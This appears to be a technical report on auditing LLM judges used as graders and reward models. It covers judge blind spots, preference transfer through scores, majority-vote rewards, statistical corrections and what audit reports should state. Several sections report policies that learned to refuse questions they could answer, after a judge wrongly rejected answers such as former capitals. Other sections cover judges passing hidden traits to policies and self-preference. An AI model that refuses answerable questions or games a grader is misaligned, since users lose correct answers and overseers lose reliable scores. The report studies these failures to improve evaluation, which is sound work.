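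A small category barely affects an average. Llama knew 11 former capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions, so refusing all 11 would lower its accuracy by 1.5 points. In the test with twelve edited verdicts, the abstention rate was slightly misleading, because the policies that had lost the category said "I don't know" to 6% of the ordinary questions and the others to 8%. The strictest judges changed which questions their policies refused without increasing the total number of refusals. Per 100 new questions, these policies refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for equally cautious policies trained with random rejections.

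A majority vote of all five judges did not prevent the loss. On PopQA, when one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. At the 35% threshold, the five-judge majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals. The majority separated right from wrong answers better than any single judge, so it might not need such a strict threshold. A looser one would have rejected only 2 to 4 of the 12, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

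### Why the knowledge survives

The policies could still name most of the capitals after training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" to force another answer, the policies trained by the four strictest judges were right on 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the capitals they had refused to name. They usually gave the same answer as before training. Training had made "I don't know" more probable than a correct answer such as "Rome", but the correct answer was usually still the most probable alternative.

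This may depend on the training recipe, which strongly penalized moving away from the untrained model. In two runs where a lenient judge trained Llama without this penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%, even with refusals blocked.

An answer key can cause a loss too. On a third question set, NQ-open, the key compared answers with a short list of accepted phrases and rejected 37–39% of correct answers. The rejections affected all kinds of questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, these models got 4% of questions right, down from 26%, so here they had lost knowledge as well.

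### Rewarded wrong answers mostly stay where they are

Wrong answers that a judge accepted had much less effect on new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorized the ones that earned a reward. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. Yue and Vance calculated this share for several kinds of grading error:

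| Grading error | Share of the effect that carries over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary, fixed set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A judge's error carries over to the policy if the policy can detect when the error applies, either from the question or from the form of its own answer. The policy can't detect which particular wrong answers a judge accepts, because those answers differ from question to question.

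This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that training the policy made its wrong answers more acceptable to judges on questions it had never seen. But those answers had changed in form, becoming shorter and neatly laid out. Wrong answers that all the judges accept also carried over more than most (26%), but their form and the kind of question explained half to two thirds of that.

### The policy's own vote as the reward

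A grader's knowledge of the right answers carried over little better to new questions. There, training with the answer key, with Sonnet, or with a judge that saw the reference answer corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training with a grader that didn't know the right answers. Yue and Vance therefore asked whether the grader needs to know anything.

Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method used no judge and no labels. Over six combinations of policy and question set, the trained policies' true reward was on average 0.2 points below that of policies trained with the real key (95% interval for the difference −1.1 to +0.7). The policies trained without the real key refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-capital questions.

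The method failed when the policy was overconfident. On TriviaQA, another of the question sets, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 agreed. Answers with 20 to 25 votes were right 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded answers that were more likely wrong than right, and the result was 3.4 points worse than with the key. Requiring 27 votes fixed this in two runs. But finding the right threshold takes labels, and 100 labels gave only a rough estimate of 15 to 31 votes. Raising the threshold everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. When all 32 answers had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the former capitals, because its confidence was slightly lower on those.

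On harder tasks, the majority answer is often wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in methods that repeat the vote during training. Rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model trained this way on competition mathematics, where its majority answer was almost never right. The model's answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. Yue and Vance's version avoids the loop by fixing the votes before training and rewarding "I don't know" where they disagree, but it would still reward a wrong answer that the votes agreed on.

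*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority votes can still work about as well as an answer key for a while. A wrong label pushes the policy in some direction. If the errors on different questions have nothing in common, those directions are unrelated and cancel out over a large batch, however many labels are wrong. In five models, the errors of majority votes were as unrelated as those of random rewards, though training with the true answers still ended ahead. The same reasoning fits the capitals, where twelve rejections don't cancel because they all concern former states and push the policy the same way.

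### A preference that travels through scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass on a preference unrelated to the text it scores. Such a transfer would be harder to see than the judges' rejections of former capitals, which were visible in their verdicts. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait from data that show no sign of it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) had already tested this for a judge's choices between answers, with copies of one Qwen model as judge and policy. Kim and Choi used GRPO, which trains the policy only on its own answers and the judge's scores.

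The policies were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, and a rule penalized any list that contained the relevant animals' names. The judge was a copy of the same model, given a preference for one animal by fine-tuning or by a prompt such as "You love sloths". Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it.

Training changes a policy for many reasons besides the judge's favorite animal, so Kim and Choi trained in pairs. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one judge preferred, say, sloths and the other lemurs. Before and after training, the researchers measured how much more probable "sloth" was than "lemur" in sentences about the policy's favorite animal, as a difference in log-probability. Then:

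transfer = ½ × (change under the sloth judge − change under the lemur judge)

In one set of eight pairs, the preference for sloths changed by −0.59 under the sloth judge and by −0.77 under the lemur judge. The paired comparison shows a transfer of +0.09 in the judge's direction, although someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the sloth judge had turned the policy against sloths.

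Kim and Choi tested 46 combinations of policy, list type, animal pair and way of giving the judge its preference. They found statistically reliable transfer in 18, always toward the judge's preferred animal. For two of these, they also split the reward into the part common to both judges and the part that differed. Training on the common part alone changed the policy about as much overall, but the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence that the difference between the judges' scores caused the transfer.

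The effect was tiny. Transfer averaged 0.035 in the 18 reliable cases, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired runs. Over all 46 combinations, transfer averaged 0.014, a difference of about 3%.

"Preference" may also be too strong a word for what the judges passed on. Kim and Choi tried other prompts in six combinations. Transfer was reliable in five of them with "You love" the animal, but also in three with "You hate" it and two with "You have read about" it. Much of the effect apparently comes from just naming the animal in the judge's prompt.

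### Four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

| Stage | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's animal affects how it scores the lists | In 45 of 46 combinations |
| Absorption | The lists it favors are ones that, when reinforced, also make the animal's name more probable | Varied widely, sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Transfer | The effect builds up over 80 training steps | In 18 of 46 |
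| Behavior | The policy names the animal more often in its answers | In 2 of 12 tested, neither reliable after correcting for the number of tests |

Judges tended to favor invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal made the judge lean toward larger or smaller ones, without any relation to the animal's real size. For the first training step, the researchers could write the outcome as a sum over all the lists:

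transfer ≈ learning rate × sum of (half the difference between the two judges' advantages × the list's effect on the preference)

The sum is positive only if the lists the sloth judge favors are mostly those that raise "sloth". Absorption is the correlation between the two quantities in the brackets. Across 35 combinations, absorption measured before training correlated at 0.49 with the final transfer, so it helps predict transfer but leaves much of it unexplained. Emission alone predicted little of the transfer.

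### Judges built on other models

A second version of the experiment swapped the models used to build the judges, so that Qwen judged Llama and Llama judged Qwen. In 45 of 46 combinations, the judge's animal still affected how it scored lists. But these judges favored different lists than the policy's own model had, and none of the 46 combinations showed reliable transfer. Average transfer was 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges built on the policy's own model. Any transfer between families was therefore probably less than a third as large.

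A larger judge from the policy's own family didn't produce detectable transfer, so avoiding transfer may not require a judge from another family. Kim and Choi tried judges with 8 billion parameters in eight of the successful combinations, and average transfer fell from 0.041 to −0.007 with judges from the same family and to 0.012 with judges from the other. The 0.041 is probably somewhat too high, because they had picked combinations that worked. Still, transfer seems to depend on whether judge and policy share the same weights, as they do when a model judges its own answers. The differences that Christian and colleagues traced to a reward model's base could reach a policy that doesn't share the reward model's weights, because they affect how the reward model scores meaningful answers.

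Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Of 12 combinations with 40 pairs of runs each, six showed reliable transfer at the end of training, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. In three Qwen combinations, the policy also became up to one percentage point more likely to choose the judge's adjective to describe itself. The researchers present this as a safety risk. It is a reason to keep testing, but a one-point shift in how a small model describes itself, after training on lists of numbers or invented words, is weak evidence of how a deployed assistant would behave.

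The type of score also limits how widely the result applies. Kim and Choi's judges returned the exact log-probability of each list, while most judges return a verdict or a whole number. Transfer still occurred when the researchers kept only the order of the eight scores in a group. A yes/no verdict would leave most answers tied and would probably transfer much less, though nobody seems to have tested this.

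### Counting rejections and refusals by kind

Before training, an auditor can check for a blind spot like the one about capitals by having the judge score the answers that the policy gives consistently. The check needs no reference answers, because consistent answers are mostly right. In Yue and Vance's data, when at least 31 of 32 samples agreed, the answer was right about 90% of the time.

Suppose policy P in the invented audit is to learn when to say "I don't know" about personal finance, with judge A as the reward. The auditor counts rejections by kind of question before training. After training, the auditor counts refusals on new questions that P could answer before, with the same number of each kind:

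| Kind of question | Answers P is sure of | Judge A rejects | P refuses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loans | 240 | 20% | 6% |
| Savings | 180 | 25% | 8% |
| Fees | 120 | 30% | 12% |
| Interest-only mortgages | 12 | 83% | 92% |
| All | 552 | 25% | 10% |

The overall figures look harmless. Blocking "I don't know" on the mortgage questions would show whether P can still answer them correctly. If the auditor finds the problem before training, the simplest fix is to have a person check the ten rejected answers and correct the verdicts, as in the test with twelve edited verdicts.

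The count is a screening tool and will miss some losses. With strict judges, it predicted fairly well which of ten kinds of question Llama would later refuse most often (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50 at the 35% and 50% thresholds). At the threshold that matched the answer key, the correlation was only 0.14. The count can also miss a blind spot that covers only part of a category. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident answers about capitals, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. The auditor should look for what the rejected answers have in common instead of relying on categories chosen in advance.

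Nobody knows yet how well this works for longer answers. Yue and Vance scored two untrained policies' replies to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The judges' rejections did not concentrate in any category, so Yue and Vance didn't train a policy.

### Training under two judges

The auditor can also use Kim and Choi's paired design, training two copies of policy P from the same weights on the same questions, one with judge A and one with judge B. If the copies then differ on some kind of question by more than repeated runs with the same judge do, the judges caused the difference. Both judges should accept the same share of P's answers at the start, because a stricter judge produces more refusals of every kind.

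Like the double difference, this comparison cancels whatever the two judges share. Llama refused 98% of the former capitals after training with the strictest Qwen judge and 94% with the strictest Mistral judge, a difference of only 4 points, although both policies had lost almost the whole category. A third copy, trained on the same questions with a reference, would reveal the loss, since Llama refused only 2% after training with the answer key. If the training questions have no reference, the policy's own vote can take its place, as long as the auditor has checked the required number of votes on a labeled sample.

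The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Three runs per version were enough to show what the twelve verdicts did. For effects as small as Kim and Choi's, the usual formula (80% power at the 5% level) is:

pairs needed ≈ (2.8 × SD between pairs ÷ average effect)²

The Llama pairs typically had a standard deviation of 0.046, so detecting a transfer of 0.035 takes about 14 pairs, or 28 training runs. Few developers will train a large model that many times, but they can run the test on a small model built on the same base, or limit it to the kinds of question where the count of rejections already looks suspicious.

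## Correcting the scores and changing the judge

After an audit, the auditor can correct the reported scores, change the judge, or do both. Correcting the scores makes the estimate of a policy's quality more accurate, but it does little to help a policy that trains on the judge's verdicts. In GRPO, for instance, subtracting a point from every score leaves every advantage unchanged.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

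In the second round of the invented audit, judge A's scores were 1.1 points above the experts' on policy P and 0.4 points above them on policy Q. The auditor therefore has to subtract 1.1 from P's scores and 0.4 from Q's. Subtracting the average difference, 0.75, from both would leave P 0.35 points too high and Q 0.35 points too low, with P still ahead. A single correction would have been enough if the two differences had been equal, but then the order of the policies would have been right without it. A third policy would need its own sample of expert scores.

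The correction is useful for the thousands of answers that only the judge has scored. For the answers that the experts scored, it only gives back the experts' averages.

If the judge and P share a blind spot, the auditor can still correct P's average score, provided the experts scored a random sample of P's answers. But the auditor still won't know which of the other answers contain the mistake. To find those, the auditor needs evidence that the judge didn't have, or a different kind of check, such as a program that recalculates the cost of the loan.

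### From acceptance rate to accuracy

With yes/no verdicts, the judge-truth gap changes with the policy's accuracy, so a fixed offset isn't enough. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the formula for the acceptance rate from the first section. If the true-accept rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts (1 − false-reject rate), that formula becomes:

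acceptance rate = false-accept rate + accuracy × (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

and therefore:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-accept rate) ÷ (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

The lenient judge in the first section's example accepted 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, or 81% of all answers. The formula gives (0.81 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70, which is the policy's true accuracy.

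Now suppose the auditor never measured the false-accept rate for this policy and instead used the same judge's 20% rate on an unrelated policy. The corrected score would be (0.81 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.87, so the correction would increase the overestimate from 11 points to 17.

The formula also breaks down when a judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, because the divisor is then close to zero. Zhou's self-trained judge was close to that point.

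### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error directly, without splitting it into two rates. It needs a small set of answers with labels, meaning verdicts from the reference, and a large set that only the judge has scored:

estimate = acceptance rate on unlabeled answers + (accuracy − acceptance rate) on labeled answers

Suppose the lenient judge accepts 81% of 10,000 unlabeled answers from policy P, and the auditor labels another 200 answers chosen at random. By luck, 144 of the 200 (72%) are right. The judge accepts 130 of those and 34 of the 56 wrong ones, or 82% in total. PPI gives 81 + (72 − 82) = 71%. The judge accepted a slightly higher share of the labeled answers than of the unlabeled ones, which suggests that the labeled answers were better than usual, so PPI lowers the estimate from 72% to 71%.

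If the judge is noisy, this adjustment adds noise of its own. A refined version therefore multiplies it by a weight:

estimate = accuracy on labeled answers + weight × (acceptance rate on unlabeled − acceptance rate on labeled)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts track the labels, and here it is about 0.4.

| Method | Estimate (truth: 70%) | 95% margin |
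|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 81.0% | ±0.8 |
| The 200 labels alone | 72.0% | ±6.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 68.6% | ±17.8 |
| Plain PPI | 71.0% | ±6.7 |
| Weighted PPI | 71.6% | ±5.8 |

The judge's own figure has by far the smallest margin and is the only one whose interval does not contain the true value. Rogan-Gladen has a very large margin because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the 72% of labeled answers that were right as a direct estimate of accuracy.

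Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that the labeled answers don't need to have the same accuracy as the unlabeled ones. Suppose an earlier version of P made the same kinds of mistakes but got only 50% of answers right. The judge would accept 75% of its answers. Using the judge's true error rates on the current version, Rogan-Gladen gives (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ 0.30 = 50%, while PPI subtracts the current version's gap of 11 points and gives 64%. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in simulations where accuracy was 50% on the unlabeled answers and varied from 25% to 75% on the labeled ones. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

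PPI is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the policy's current answers. Rogan-Gladen suits labeled answers whose mix of right and wrong differs from that of the current answers, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. So an auditor can't simply reuse labels from an unrelated policy with either method. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. That could help with a bias toward length, but nobody can group unlabeled answers by a mistake that the judge fails to detect.

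*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the labeled data to keep the error rates within a plausible range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, mostly when labels were scarce. The labeled and unlabeled answers still have to come from the same policy.

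Their analysis also shows that the judge's false-reject rate matters more for strong policies and its false-accept rate matters more for weak ones. If a policy is right 95% of the time, a small error in the assumed false-reject rate shifts the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in the assumed false-accept rate, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one.

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

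The table above is discouraging, since 10,000 verdicts from the judge narrowed the margin only from 6.2 to 5.8 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that this is a general problem. If phi is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, then for any unbiased method and any number of verdicts:

labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − phi²) × labels needed without it

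They then prove that phi² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the policy is right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

Suppose, for example, that a policy gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. The judge helps most if its ten mistakes are all rejections of right answers. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right and need no labels. The 20 it rejects are half right and half wrong, and its verdict doesn't help to tell them apart. About 56% of the original uncertainty remains, so the auditor still needs about 56% as many labels as without the judge. If the judge's ten mistakes were all acceptances of wrong answers, it would accept every answer and save no labels, although it would still agree with the labels 90% of the time.

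High agreement and a judge-truth gap of zero don't guarantee any savings. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The verdicts match the labels on 90.5% of answers and the gap is zero, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

These are the labels needed to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within 3 points, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge:

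| Judge | Agreement with labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 896 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 60% of wrong answers | 75% | 786 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 87% | 465 |
| Best possible judge that is no more accurate than the policy | 70% or less | At least 448 |

The stricter judge is more accurate than the policy, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but it still doesn't quite halve the number of labels needed. An auditor who can't collect about 450 labels per policy shouldn't expect a judge to make up for the missing labels.

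Dorner and colleagues found that judges reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two in nearly all their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench. The clear exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models, only on assumptions such as the auditor sampling answers uniformly. Larger reductions are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could at best cut the number of labels to a quarter.

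Without labels, even the ranking of policies can be wrong. Suppose a judge marks yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and several policies are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions it gets wrong. A policy loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong, so the best policy ranks last.

### Another family or a better prompt

Choosing a judge from another family removes favoritism toward the policy, but not tastes that the families share. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of pairs where the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share where it preferred the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, so switching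 from Gemini to Claude would have reduced the bias only slightly. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73–97% of the time.

Soumik also compared nine ways of reducing bias without changing the model. In the most successful, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria, then did the same with the answers in the opposite order. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised agreement with human preferences by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%, and by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant.

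Some of the improvement may come from ties. The method declares a tie whenever a judge picks different winners in the two orders, and MT-Bench's human labels include ties, so a judge could agree with the labels more often without getting better at picking the stronger answer. The labels also record what people preferred, so the result doesn't show whether the judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

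Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking judges to reason first doesn't eliminate self-preference either. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test on MATH-500 with judges that did so, Qwen 2.5 7B still gave its own wrong answers 18.9 points more of the vote than it gave other models' wrong answers.

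A better prompt helps a judge apply what it knows more carefully. It is unlikely to correct a fact that the judge has wrong.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing names isn't enough if a judge responds to familiar wording, so *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) changed the wording too. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices, then judged their own answers against other models'. The paper focuses on pairs where only the other model was right.

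Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize the answer as its own and less likely to choose it. The same edits had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the change.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. With no difference in style left, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, which in these pairs was the wrong one. In this report's terms, the edits had reduced self-preference, and what remained was closer to an ordinary mistake that judge and policy share. Self-preference and shared mistakes are hard to separate completely here because the judge and policy were the same model.

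Hiding authorship is still worthwhile when the audit has found extra credit. To do this, an auditor can have an unrelated model reword all the answers, then see whether the double difference shrinks. The auditor should also check that the rewording doesn't correct or introduce mistakes.

### Putting a reference answer in view

A reference answer lets the judge compare a response with something other than its own knowledge, which should help most with mistakes it shares with the model. But judges don't always follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges erred mostly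 by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Detailed instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem for the judges that had it.

This raises a concern about blind spots, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge over the reference would keep accepting its own mistakes. However, many of the replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who isn't a footballer as the best goalkeeper, so there was some reason to reject them. Another part of the experiment, which is closer to a real blind spot, used only questions that the judge had answered wrongly. Grading was nearly as accurate with the correct answer as the reference as it was with the judge's own wrong answer, which suggests that judges did follow correct references that contradicted their own answers.

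Incomplete references create a different kind of error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It accepted only 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered right, often because they were less specific than the official answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% according to the judge and 72% according to people. If used as a reward, such a judge could teach a policy to avoid right answers. Adding judges wouldn't help, because averaging can't remove an error that comes from the reference they share (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026).

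### Showing the judge the evidence

Many judges see only the question and the answer, even when the answer depends on a document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost. A judge that didn't see the passages found nothing wrong with this reply in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price per square foot in one of them.

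In an experiment on the effect of the source document, three judges checked 1,100 claims with and without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the document was still 18.8 percentage points below the worst score with it.

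The judge needs the correct source, because a wrong one leads to more false complaints than no source at all. On answers to questions about retrieved passages, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a source, 7.5 with the correct source and 20.9 with a source that belonged to another question. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text.

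Kumar and colleagues also tested when a reference answer can replace the source. The results depended on whether the task has one right answer:

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference | 61.8% | About 90% |

A good summary can include facts that the reference summary leaves out. The judge flagged 70% of correct sentences as errors when it was given both the article and the reference summary, compared with 31% when it was given only the article. This comparison used one judge and one set of news articles, but repeated runs gave almost the same result.

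A judge that lacks information it needs can also damage a system that acts on its feedback. Two models wrote responses that met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After they revised their work using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70%. When they revised without any comments, it rose from 84% to 87%, and when they were given an accurate list of failures, it rose to 90%. The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. This often happens in real systems, where the constraints are in a system prompt that the judge never sees.

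Giving a judge evidence can't correct its faulty reasoning. If judge A sees the loan contract but still treats compound interest as simple interest, it will accept P's wrong total. Having A commit to its own answer first won't help, nor will adding judges that make the same mistake. Checking the total with a calculator or a short program would catch the error.

### What an audit report should state

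*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges has three parts: scoring the same output several times, measuring agreement with experts beyond chance, and comparing at least two models. These are sensible minimum checks, but only the second can reveal an error that all the judges share. The guidance also suggests using consensus between models to spot declining quality without immediate human review, but this consensus would miss shared errors.

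An overall agreement figure can also hide differences between policies. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short anonymous note, describes a grader based on GPT-5 that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader's scores matched the experts' less closely on capable OpenAI models. The note calls this self-bias, but it also reports that agreement was generally highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from human work. Separating self-bias from the effect of capability would require agreement figures for equally capable models from other developers.

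The report also has to describe the grader that produced the published scores. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card, the public document on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published runs didn't yet include that change.

For policy P, the main entries in a report might be:

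| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Relation between judge and policy | Judge A and P have the same base model, and judge A supplied P's rewards |
| What the judge saw | Question, answer and scoring criteria, but not the loan contract |
| Reference | A program that recalculates each cost; a person reread every disagreement and a sample of the agreements |
| Labeled sample | 200 of P's answers, chosen at random after training |
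| Verdicts on right answers | 130 accepted, 14 rejected |
| Verdicts on wrong answers | 34 accepted, 22 rejected |
| Accuracy | 81% according to the judge; 72% after weighted PPI (95% interval 66% to 77%) |
| Favoritism | Double difference with judge B of 1.0 on the 10-point scale (0.65 to 1.35) |
| Known blind spots | Simple instead of compound interest: 18 of 20 such answers accepted |

The report should also give the exact version of each model, the full prompt and the acceptance threshold. If any of these changes, or if P trains further, the auditor needs new labels before reusing the correction.
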